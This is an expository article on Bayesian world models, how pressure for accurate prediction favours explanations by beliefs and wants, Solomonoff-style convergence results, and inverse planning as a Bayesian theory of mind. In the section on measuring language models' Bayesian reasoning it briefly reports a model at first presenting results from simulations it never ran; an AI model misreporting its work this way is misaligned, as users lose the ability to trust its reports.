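# Bayesian world models and the pressure to model other agents accurately

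## What a Bayesian world model is and why it includes other agents

A Bayesian world model is a representation that assigns probabilities to possible states of the world and to what follows from each, and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as data come in. The rule goes back to an essay by the English minister Thomas Bayes, published in 1763. Statisticians use such models to draw conclusions from incomplete data, cognitive scientists use them to describe human thinking, and some AI researchers hope to build safer systems around them.

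Much of what a world model has to predict is the behaviour of agents. An agent here is a person, animal, organisation or program whose behaviour an observer can predict by treating it as choosing actions based on its beliefs and wants. A Bayesian learner doesn't have to be told to look for agents, because if hypotheses that include beliefs and wants predict the data better than their rivals, Bayes' rule shifts probability toward them.

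### A lamp and a hidden switch

Suppose an observer checks once a minute whether a lamp in a window across the street is on. It is on for the first four checks and off for the next four. The observer has two hypotheses, where a hypothesis is any account of the world definite enough to assign probabilities to observations. Under the flicker hypothesis, the lamp is faulty and is equally likely to be on or off each minute. Under the switch hypothesis, the lamp is controlled by a wall switch the observer can't see. The switch is equally likely to start in either position and has a one in ten chance of changing each minute.

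Each hypothesis starts with a prior, its probability before we see the data. One common way to set priors uses description length, the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis down. Each extra bit halves the prior. Suppose the switch hypothesis takes two more bits than the other hypothesis, because its description has to include a switch and how often it moves. Its prior is then a quarter of the other's, 0.2 against 0.8.

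The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data observed. For the flicker hypothesis that is one half multiplied by itself eight times, about 0.004. For the switch hypothesis it is one half for the first minute, 0.9 for each of the six minutes without a change and 0.1 for the single change, which comes to about 0.027. Bayes' rule combines the two ingredients:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / Σ P(e | h′) P(h′)

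Here h is a hypothesis, e is the evidence, and the sum runs over every hypothesis on the list. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The posterior is about 0.63 for the switch hypothesis and 0.37 for the flicker hypothesis. Updating minute by minute, using each posterior as the prior for the next observation, gives the same answer.

A Bayesian predicts the next minute by averaging the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posteriors, rather than relying only on the most probable hypothesis. The switch hypothesis gives a 0.9 chance that the lamp stays off and the flicker hypothesis gives 0.5, and the weighted average is 0.75. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) value this averaging for safety. When two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is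 harmful, the average still accounts for the possible harm, whereas ordinary training can settle by accident on the explanation that doesn't imply harm.

Log loss scores such forecasts by taking minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, measured in bits when the base is 2. The forecast of 0.75 has a loss of about 0.4 bits if the lamp stays off and 2 bits if it comes on. Forecasters minimize their expected log loss by stating the probabilities they really hold.

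The position of the switch is a latent variable, which the observer never sees but infers because it helps explain what they do see. The switch hypothesis is also a small causal model. A causal model gives each variable an equation that sets its value from its direct causes plus some independent chance. The lamp's state depends on the switch, and the switch's position depends on where it was a minute ago, unless chance moves it. Unlike a record of correlations, this model distinguishes seeing a change from making one. Seeing the lamp go dark is evidence that someone has moved the switch, but a person who makes it go dark by smashing the bulb learns nothing about the switch.

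Bayes' rule redistributes probability among hypotheses the learner already has. Wu (2026) argues in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that, in causal learning, updating explains how a learner's confidence changes but not how the learner acquired the concepts involved. An observer whose hypotheses included no switches would never infer one, however long they watched, and the same is true of agents.

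### Why learners have to approximate

The sum in the rule is trivial with two hypotheses, but thirty hidden switches already have more than a billion possible arrangements at a single moment, and a realistic world model has far more than thirty unknowns. Bengio and colleagues give the example of wet grass. It is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it rains, but calculating how likely it is that it rained, given wet grass, requires adding up snow, sleet, sprinklers and everything else the question left out. A short description of the world does not make the calculation much easier. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, yet no computer can work out perfect play.

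Approximation with a neural network moves most of this work into training. Engineers train the network on many questions, using an objective that reaches its minimum only when the answers match the posterior. The network can then answer a new question quickly, without redoing the sum. This is called amortised inference, because the computation used in training is spread over all later questions. Bengio and colleagues propose to train largely on cases simulated from the learner's own world model, so that more computing power brings the answers closer to the posterior even without new data.

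They acknowledge that researchers have so far used these methods only on narrow theories, short enough for a small network to write out, and that the network can miss a good theory altogether. They compare the search to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where a peak that nobody happens to walk over may never be mapped.

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on tasks with a known exact posterior that a network could not solve by memorising. The transformers matched the posterior with errors between one thousandth and one ten-thousandth of a bit. Simpler networks of the same capacity had errors orders of magnitude larger. The architecture can therefore perform Bayesian inference, but these results don't establish whether a transformer trained on ordinary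 text does.

### Two kinds of system

Some systems have the posterior as their explicit training target. The main example is the Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor returns 0.05. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require a training objective that is zero only when every answer equals the posterior. They accept that no real system will reach zero, and that the remaining error depends on computing power and on the modelling restrictions the system's designers impose.

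Language models, by contrast, are initially trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), a task that does not explicitly involve hypotheses or posteriors. Given the sentence about Montreal, a language model produces probabilities for how the text might continue, not probabilities of rain.

Even so, good next-word prediction resembles Bayesian inference. Every document has an author, a topic and a purpose that the reader cannot see directly, and the best possible prediction averages over the possibilities, weighted by how probable each is given the text so far. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) applies this idea to models that learn a task from examples in their prompt. It divides their error into two parts. The first is the distance between the model and an ideal Bayesian predictor. The second comes from uncertainty about which task the prompt contains,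 which also affects the ideal predictor and shrinks as examples accumulate.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) gives a condition under which a pure next-step predictor counts as having a latent variable, meaning that it behaves as if it were averaging over some hidden quantity, although nobody built one in. Roughly, the predictor's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it would make after one more observation. Existing language models do not reliably meet this condition. *Position: Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent* (2026) reviews the mixed evidence, including tests in which models' predictions violated the condition, and concludes that Bayesian behaviour need not hold in general.

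The most direct measurements come from Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They invented worlds with eight classes of fictional protein and six possible experiments, gave language models the prior and all the relevant probabilities, and compared the models' stated beliefs with the exact posterior. When the models had to answer at once, their beliefs diverged from the posterior after a few experiments, and they ended up giving the true class over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian did. Recent models came close to the exact answer when they could reason at length first. In a harder version that no formula solves, Gemini 2.5 Pro at first reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

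This is good evidence that a language model can do Bayesian inference as a task, when someone supplies the hypotheses and the numbers. It is weaker evidence about the beliefs a model implicitly holds in ordinary use. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related events in separate chats, a model's probabilities contradicted one another in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every model and rule tested. The stronger models avoided most of these contradictions when the questions were in a single chat. The researchers suspect that the models lack a lasting representation shared across conversations, which is what a world model would be.

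### Why agents cannot be left out

Suppose someone across the street turns a light on and off. An observer who knows only that the light changes about once every ten minutes will make tolerable forecasts but never improve. An observer who works out that a tenant comes home at six and likes to read will forecast better, and will also have a fair idea of what happens when the bulb burns out. Many of the events people want to forecast, unlike rain, depend on people's plans. These include prices, elections, wars and whether shops in Montreal open on 1 January.

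Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, complains that engineers usually picture a world model as something like a physics engine. Worden argues that an AI system's actions have unforeseen effects on the social world as much as on the physical one, so a model meant to anticipate them has to cover how people think and behave.

The training data are another reason for a world model to include other agents. Most of the available text consists of people saying things, and people say things for reasons. The Scientist AI design therefore records most sources as communication acts, meaning events in which a given source said a given thing at a given time, whether or not it is true. One example in the 2026 paper is the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The shape of the Earth alone is not enough to predict that sentence, so a model that predicts it well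 needs some representation of what its writers believe or want others to believe.

Bengio and colleagues list agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs among the things no dataset records directly, so a learner can at best infer their probability. They expect a good model to contain a causal order in which states of the world cause people's beliefs, and those beliefs affect what people say. Beliefs and wants are then latent variables like the switch, though much harder to infer.

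### From universal prediction to the Scientist AI

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed an early way to build the list of hypotheses, which was to include every computer program. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) bases a sequence's prior probability on the programs that make a universal computer print it, giving shorter programs more weight. The list therefore includes programs that simulate a tenant who likes reading. No computer can carry out the full calculation, and being on the list guarantees a hypothesis about an agent only a prior above zero.

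The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict how something will behave. In the physical stance, one predicts it from physical state and physical law, as one does with a planet, and in principle one could predict a person this way too. In the design stance, one predicts it from what it is built to do, as people do with a computer when they think about its menus and not its circuits. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes his procedure for the third, the intentional stance, in which one treats the object as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

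Dennett compared a Martian who can compute the path of every particle with an Earthling who overhears one side of a phone call. The Earthling learns from the call that someone will be home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and picking up wine on the way. Both predict that a car will arrive in the drive and two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian needs an enormous calculation, and without the intentional stance would find the Earthling's success miraculous. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett says that human affairs contain patterns that impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor", whatever the physical details.

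Dennett went on to argue that anything this strategy predicts well really is a believer. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any such thing as an intentional system "whatever its innards". Many philosophers object to that, but a Bayesian learner doesn't need to settle the question. It only needs descriptions in terms of beliefs and wants to predict well for their length. The assumption that agents are rational is a more practical problem, because people forget, misjudge and act against their own interests. A usable agent model therefore has to specify how the agent chooses as well as what it believes and wants.

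From the late 1990s, Bayesian cognitive scientists turned ideas like these into working models of human thought. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) describes the resulting view of the mind, in which people's world models contain models of other agents, including approximations of those agents' own world models. Since about 2015, probabilistic programming languages have let researchers write an agent as a program and run inference on it. Tenenbaum doubts that learning patterns in text is a good route to modeling other agents this way, which is one reason to distinguish language models from systems with an explicit posterior.

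Bengio began writing about an AI modelled on an idealised scientist in 2023. The 2025 paper adopted Solomonoff's preference for short hypotheses and proposed one network to generate causal theories and a second to answer questions using them. In a talk that November, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio described giving verified facts a different syntax from claims people have made. The 2026 paper turned the proposal into a formal argument that a system could predict agents, including deceitful ones, without becoming an agent itself.

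That argument depends on what a learner's models of agents are like, and so does the hope that language models understand the people who use them. How far does the need to predict accurately lead a learner to model other agents accurately, and what else is needed where prediction isn't enough?

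## Why better prediction favours explanations by beliefs and wants

Bayes' rule contains no term for agents. If explanations by beliefs and wants have an advantage, it has to come through the prior or the likelihood. To compare an agent model A with a rival T, divide the rule for one by the rule for the other. The sum over all hypotheses cancels, which leaves

P(A | e) / P(T | e) = [P(A) / P(T)] × [P(e | A) / P(e | T)]

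The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data were under A than under T. Taking base-2 logarithms turns this product into a sum measured in bits. A's extra description length counts against it once, while the log loss it saves keeps adding up as observations come in. A overtakes T when the total bits saved exceed its extra description length.

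### Sixty restaurants

Suppose an observer follows a diner who eats in a different restaurant every evening. Each restaurant offers two dishes, and the observer tries to predict which one the diner will order.

Hypothesis T is a table that lists, for each restaurant, the diner's chance of ordering the first dish. At the start, every value from 0 to 1 is equally probable for each entry. On a first visit the table therefore gives each dish a probability of one half, which means a log loss of 1 bit whatever the diner orders. Observing the diner at one restaurant doesn't help the observer predict the order at the next.

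Hypothesis A is an agent model in which the diner wants to avoid meat, believes the menu, and orders accordingly nine times in ten. If A takes 15 more bits to state than T, the odds against A start at 2^15 to 1, or about 33,000 to 1.

A gives a probability of 0.9 to the dish it picks out. When the diner orders that dish, A gains log2(0.9/0.5), about 0.85 bits, on the table. When the diner orders the other one, A loses log2(0.5/0.1), about 2.3 bits, so one surprise cancels nearly three successes. If A is right nine times in ten, its average cost per choice is

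0.9 × log2(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log2(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

That saves about 0.53 bits per restaurant, so A makes up its 15-bit deficit after about 28 restaurants. After 60, A has saved nearly 32 bits and leads by about 17, which puts the odds near 120,000 to 1 in its favour.

The diner's belief also belongs in the model only if it improves predictions enough to justify the added complexity. A simpler hypothesis, that the diner orders whichever dish contains no meat, makes the same predictions as A as long as the menus are accurate. Suppose that one evening the restaurant swaps the two descriptions by mistake. A now gives a probability of 0.9 to the dish with meat, and the simpler hypothesis gives it 0.1. If the diner orders that dish, A gains about 3.2 bits over the simpler hypothesis. If the reference to the menu makes A six bits longer, two such orders are enough to outweigh the extra length.

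### One want, many situations

The table needs a new entry for every restaurant, but the diner's aversion to meat only has to be stated once. This compression across contexts creates the pressure toward agent models. It favours them when one set of beliefs and wants accounts for many choices that would otherwise need separate explanations.

A description in terms of beliefs and wants isn't always shorter than a mechanical one. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) works through some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which a wish to reach the ground would not explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its goal and its switching rule are about equally short to state. The neural network in a Go program may only react to the board, but its goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few words, while a mechanical description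 of it would be an enormous list of numbers.

They then calculated the comparison. A triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, its next move depends only on the kind of square in front of it and on its last move. That makes 24 contexts, each with its own unknown probabilities. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with an unknown error rate. The two hypotheses start at even odds.

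Bayes' rule favours the agent hypothesis for some movements and the device hypothesis for others. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its moves took about 16 bits to encode under the agent hypothesis and about 26 under the device hypothesis, so the odds were more than 900 to 1 in favour of the agent. The agent hypothesis was also favoured when the triangle took 66 steps over a route that needed only 36. But when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its moves took 26 bits under the device hypothesis and 54 under the agent hypothesis. The device hypothesis was also strongly favoured when the triangle turned at every wall.

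Bengio and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the training data of the Scientist AI. They expect hidden facts to be central to the hypotheses that dominate the posterior. One fact about a chemical compound can explain what many people say about it in many contexts, whereas a hypothesis that treats the statements as basic has to account for each context separately. They add that theories in psychology posit hidden causes for similar reasons. They have not proved this and present it as a premise for engineers to test.

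Fifteen bits can describe a diner only because the learner also has a general account of how beliefs and wants turn into actions. Written from scratch, that account could take thousands of bits, but the learner can reuse it for other people. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits, and each diner adds 15. If the agent model saves about 17 bits per diner after 60 restaurants, net of those 15, the total saving makes up for the 10,000 bits after roughly 600 diners.

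### What weakens the pressure

The sixty choices favoured the agent model so heavily because they came from sixty restaurants. If the diner instead goes ten times to each of six restaurants, the observer can fill in the table. The figures below are totals in bits, assuming that nine in ten orders match the agent model's prediction in each restaurant with repeat visits.

| Restaurants | Visits to each | Table | Agent model, with its extra 15 bits |
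|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| 60 | 1 | 60.0 | 43.1 |
| 6 | 10 | 40.7 | 43.1 |
| 6 | 20 | 71.8 | 71.3 |

With ten visits to each of six restaurants, the table is ahead. The agent model catches up at about twenty visits to each, because the table's early mistakes still count against it. With a single restaurant, the agent model would need around 600 million visits to catch up.

Economists have found the same pattern in human choices. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, compared four ways of predicting how much money people consider as good as a given gamble. Two were economic models, which describe a person's preferences about risk, and two were flexible machine-learning methods with no such structure. The flexible methods were usually slightly better when the training and test data came from the same group of people, but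 the economic models were more reliable when the data came from different groups. The researchers measured this by dividing each method's error by the best achievable error. From the 5th to the 95th percentile, this ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, one of the economic models, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, a standard machine-learning method.

The flexible methods did worse when the gambles were different, much as the table does in a new restaurant. When Andrews and colleagues kept to groups that had faced the same gambles, all the methods transferred about equally well, so the gap did not come mainly from the change of people. This is evidence about wants more than beliefs, since the gambles came with their odds stated. It also covers only one kind of decision. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points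 out that success in one domain need not carry over to another, and that contests on single tasks leave out much of what economic models are for, because economists mean them to work across very different problems. It calls for comparisons over a broad range of problems, which would also better test the pressure described here.

Erratic behaviour also weakens the pressure. If the diner follows the agent model's prediction only six times in ten, and the model assigns that prediction a probability of 0.6, it saves about 0.03 bits per choice and needs more than 500 restaurants to catch up with the table. An overconfident model does worse. If it keeps assigning 0.9 to the dish it predicts but is right less than about 73 per cent of the time, it falls further behind the table with every meal.

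In a narrow range of contexts, a shorter rule can predict as well as the agent model. For example, if every menu lists the meatless dish second, "orders the second dish" predicts the diner's choices equally well. The agent model predicts better only when a menu lists the meatless dish in a different position.

The learner's hypotheses must also include a good agent model. In another of the grid experiments, the triangle set off toward one balloon and then changed course for a different one. An agent model with a fixed goal needed about 133 bits to encode the triangle's moves, while the device model needed 93. An observer with only those two hypotheses would have concluded that the triangle was a device. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent to switch goals occasionally, and the agent model needed only 44 bits. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, both hypotheses needed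 slightly more than the 200 bits that guessing would need.

How much the prior favours agent models is itself a choice. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes the usual Bayesian view that every prior expresses assumptions which suit some circumstances and not others. If the language for writing hypotheses has a short word for "wants", agent models have shorter descriptions, and so higher prior probability, than they would in a language without one.

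### What the convergence theorems promise

A Bayesian learner averages its hypotheses, so it can benefit from the agent model before that model comes out ahead. The average always gives the data at least the agent model's prior times the probability that the agent model gives them. In the restaurant example, the learner's total log loss therefore exceeds the agent model's by at most about 15 bits, however many restaurants the diner visits. Sterkenburg gives the general bound, which is log2(1/w) bits for a hypothesis with prior w. It holds for every possible sequence of data, even if every hypothesis on the list is false.

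If the list contains the truth, more follows. Solomonoff's bound limits the total squared error of his universal mixture:

Σ_t E[ Σ_a (μ(a | past) − M(a | past))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2, up to a constant

Here μ is the process that produces the data and M is the mixture. The inner sum runs over the possible next observations a, and E averages over the pasts that μ might produce. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, and the constant depends on the choice of universal computer. The right-hand side does not grow with time, so large errors must eventually become rare. If a 1,000-bit program generates a sequence of two-way choices, then, ignoring the constant, the mixture's probabilities can be wrong by 0.1 or more on at most about 35,000 occasions on average, however long the sequence is.

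The reason is easiest to see when nothing is random. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) considers a learner that follows the weighted majority of the hypotheses still consistent with the data. Every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true hypothesis is never eliminated, so if its prior weight is 2^−15, the learner makes at most 15 mistakes. A learner that instead adopts the simplest consistent hypothesis discards hypotheses one at a time, so it can make far more mistakes before it reaches the true one.

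Solomonoff's bound assumes that some program, possibly a probabilistic one, could generate the data. Even if that is true of people, the shortest program for a particular diner might have to cover memory, appetite and much else. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) acknowledges as a well-known weakness that the process generating the data may be too complex for the bound to offer much reassurance. For real people, the comparison with a rough agent model is therefore the more useful guarantee. It is weaker, but it doesn't require a complete model of a person.

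The guarantee also holds for a mixture that no computer can calculate. Sterkenburg presents an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any such predictor, one can compute a sequence it never learns to predict, by choosing at each step an outcome that the predictor gives a probability of at most one half.

Approximation can increase prediction error, especially for unusual cases. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor whose expected log loss, on data drawn from the mixture, is η bits above the minimum. They show that for a process with prior w, the additional squared error can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor. With a prior of 2^−15 and an η of 0.01 bits, their bound allows a total error of about 376, compared with about 10 for the exact mixture. But averaged over all processes,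 weighted by their priors, the extra error is only proportional to η. An approximate learner could therefore predict most people well and still do badly with someone whose way of choosing has a low prior.

Solomonoff's bound also requires a hypothesis about everything the learner observes, including which restaurants are open and what they serve, but the agent model covers only what the diner orders. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that the usual way of deriving the bound does not guarantee learning a rule that holds only at selected points in a wider stream of observations. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) gives convergence rates on the observations that a computable pattern fixes, for predictors modified so that their probabilities for the next observation add up to one. The probabilities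 in Solomonoff's original predictor need not add up to one.

Solomonoff's bound concerns the next observation. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about forecasts of the whole future. It applies when the learner gives a positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive, a condition known as absolute continuity. Let d be the largest difference between the learner's probability and the true probability for any future event, such as the diner never ordering meat again. Under this condition, d shrinks to zero with probability one as the data accumulate, and the learner's opinions are said to merge with the truth. A mixture over a countable list that contains the true process meets the condition. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is also essentially necessary for merging in this sense.

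Reasonable learners can fail to meet the theorem's condition. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, simulates two observers of a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. Both have smooth priors over every possible bias, but one expects few heads and the other many. Each therefore gives zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65, so the theorem does not cover this case, although a different theorem does. After 600 flips, their probabilities for the next flip differ by about 0.01, but their probabilities for some long-run events still differ by 0.23.

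The theorem also does not set a timetable. For 999 evenings, a diner who will give up vegetarianism on the thousandth may look exactly like one who never will. Hutter makes the same point with a sequence of ones that changes to zeros after n steps. No bound on how long the learner will have to wait can depend only on the priors.

### Predictions converge, explanations need not

Hutter stresses that prediction can succeed even if the posterior never settles on one hypothesis. Two hypotheses may assign increasingly similar probabilities to each new observation while the odds between them keep rising and falling. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, shows with a small calculation why this needn't harm the forecast. If one hypothesis has a posterior of 0.95 and gives an outcome a probability of 0.70, and its rival gives the same outcome 0.69, the average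 is 0.6995. Moving weight from one to the other would change the forecast by at most 0.01. Because the two probabilities are so close, the outcome also provides hardly any evidence about which hypothesis is right.

Good predictions don't require a hypothesis labelled as an agent. Solomonoff's list includes every program, so some of the programs labelled as devices contain a planner, a goal and a model of the menu. Orseau and colleagues point out that, under this prior, describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that interprets agent descriptions. The compression therefore doesn't depend on the label. A trained network might also reach the right probabilities in a way that involves neither beliefs nor wants.

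The diner may avoid meat for the sake of animals or on medical advice. If both motives lead to the same order in every restaurant, the odds between them stay at their prior value however many meals the observer sees, which is consistent with the theorems. The motives lead to different orders when a restaurant serves meat grown from cells without killing an animal, and the observer's forecast then depends on the prior. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds for this kind of problem. They assume that a world model guides the agent's behaviour, and work out how much past behaviour alone can determine about what the agent will do in a new setting.

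## How beliefs and wants are inferred from actions

The agent model of the diner already included the diner's belief and want. Usually an observer sees only the actions and has to infer the beliefs and wants behind them. Inverse planning does this by finding which beliefs and wants would have made the actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare it to vision. Computer graphics calculates an image from a description of a scene, and vision recovers the scene from the image. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others theory of mind, so researchers often call these models Bayesian theories of mind.

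### Running a plan backwards

To infer an agent's beliefs and wants from its actions, an observer first needs a model of how the agent gets from its surroundings to an action. In the model that Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) present in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, the agent perceives whatever is in its line of sight and updates its beliefs about the world by Bayes' rule. It then plans by working out how well each available action would serve its wants, given those beliefs and the effort involved. Computer scientists call this kind of planning problem, in which the agent sees only part of the world, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

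If the model assumed perfect planning, a single slip by the agent would rule out the true hypothesis for good. Most inverse planning therefore uses a noisy choice rule called softmax:

P(a | b, w) = exp(β U(a; b, w)) / Σ exp(β U(a′; b, w))

Here a is an action, b is the agent's beliefs, w is its wants, and the sum runs over every action a′ that the agent could take. U is the expected utility of an action, meaning what the agent can expect to gain from it minus what it can expect to lose. The rationality parameter β controls how noisy the agent's choices are. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. Whenever β is above 0, mistakes that lose more expected utility are rarer than mistakes that lose less.

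Bayes' rule then turns the model around:

P(b₀, b₁, w, p, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, w) × P(b₁ | p, b₀) × P(p | s) × P(b₀, w, s)

Here s is the situation, p is the agent's percept, and b₀ and b₁ are the agent's beliefs before and after perceiving. From left to right, the factors describe choice, belief updating, perception and the observer's prior. The sign ∝ means the observer still has to divide by the sum over all hypotheses. Because the situation is one of the unknowns, an observer can also learn about the world by watching someone who has a better view of it.

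### A passer-by and two cafés

Suppose a person walks past a nearby café, A, to a more distant one, B. Before seeing this, an observer thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the person prefers B and, independently, a 0.2 probability that the person thinks A is closed. Someone who prefers A and thinks it is open chooses B with probability 0.1. Everyone else chooses B with probability 0.9. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, these choice probabilities correspond to a utility gap of about 2.2 between the cafés.

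| Prefers | Thinks A is | Prior | Chance of choosing B | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | open | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.621 |
| B | closed | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.155 |
| A | open | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.069 |
| A | closed | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.155 |

The products add up to 0.58, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors. From this one action, the observer has raised the probability that the person prefers B from 0.5 to about 0.78, and the probability that they think A is closed from 0.2 to 0.31.

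If the observer now learns that the person does think A is closed, only the two "closed" rows remain. They are equal, so the probability of a preference for B falls back to 0.5. The belief accounts for the walk, so the walk is no longer evidence of a preference, an effect statisticians call explaining away. If the observer doesn't know the belief, some uncertainty would remain even if people always chose the better option, because the probability of a preference for B would rise only to 0.83. More walks to B would not separate a preference for B from a preference for A combined with the belief that A is closed, just as more meals could not separate the diner's two motives.

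Distinguishing beliefs from wants also improves predictions. If nothing changes, the person will go to B again tomorrow with probability 0.84. If the observer sees them read a sign saying that A is open, the probability drops to 0.72. A rule based only on past walks would give the same forecast in both cases.

### Mazes and food trucks

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people reason in this way. They showed participants short animations of a circle moving through a maze with a wall in it, and described the circle as an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 animations that paused partway, and rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked goals. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien was pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched complete paths and predicted the alien's route from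 a new starting place.

The aliens could see the whole maze, so the models had to infer their goals but not their beliefs. Three models used inverse planning with different assumptions about goals, and another used the simple heuristic that the alien wanted whatever it had last moved toward. The table gives each model's correlation with the participants' average judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The researchers fitted the models to some of the animations and tested them on the rest.

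| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because both favored the same goal for most paths. The exceptions involved a gap in the wall. If the alien walked around the wall when a gap offered a shorter route to goal B, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even while the alien's latest steps fitted both goals equally well. People were taking into account a route the alien hadn't used, as the inverse-planning models did but the heuristic couldn't.

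No single assumption about goals worked best across all the experiments, so Baker and colleagues calculated how probable each model made the aliens' movements. In every experiment, the model that made the movements most probable also best matched people's judgements. People seem to have chosen which kind of goal to infer by comparing likelihoods, the same comparison that favours agent models in the first place.

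The 2017 experiments added beliefs. In one animation, a student leaves an office and sees a Korean food truck. The student walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that the student's favourite was Mexican food and that the student had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, so a model that treats goals as visible objects can't produce that inference.

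Sixteen people rated the student's wants and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the path of someone looking for a favourite food cart and had to work out where three hidden carts were. The researchers compared the full model with one in which the agent already knows where everything is, one in which walking takes no effort, and one that uses motion cues without mental states.

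| Model | Wants | Beliefs | Location of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion cues matched people's judgements about beliefs as well as the full model did, which weakens the case for mental states on that measure. But the cues needed ten fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second, where they did much worse. The full model carried over with a different value of β, because it represents a want once instead of needing a new table for every situation.

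These correlations measure how closely the model agrees with human observers, not how accurately it infers what agents believe and want. Baker and colleagues also left out five of the 78 scenarios they had generated, because the behaviour in them didn't fit the assumption of a rational agent. The results therefore support inverse planning as an account of how people interpret sensible behaviour in simple spaces, but they don't show how well it would infer a real pedestrian's beliefs.

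### Putting beliefs into words

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, extended the method beyond ratings of trucks and parking spaces to more of what people say about one another's beliefs, using sentences such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty". Participants watched a character search boxes for coloured keys to unlock doors on the way to one of four gems. Some participants wrote sentences about what the character believed, and about 190 others rated a selection of those sentences.

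A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, translates each sentence into a formula about the probabilities the character assigns. "Believes" means a probability of at least 0.75, "might" at least 0.20 and "must" at least 0.95. The program then uses inverse planning to infer which beliefs would explain the character's movements, and checks how well the formula fits those beliefs. If the character walks away from box 3, the sentence about box 3 being empty becomes more plausible. If the character then finds box 2 empty and heads back toward box 3, the sentence becomes less plausible, and the character now seems to think a key is more likely to be in box 3 than in box 1.

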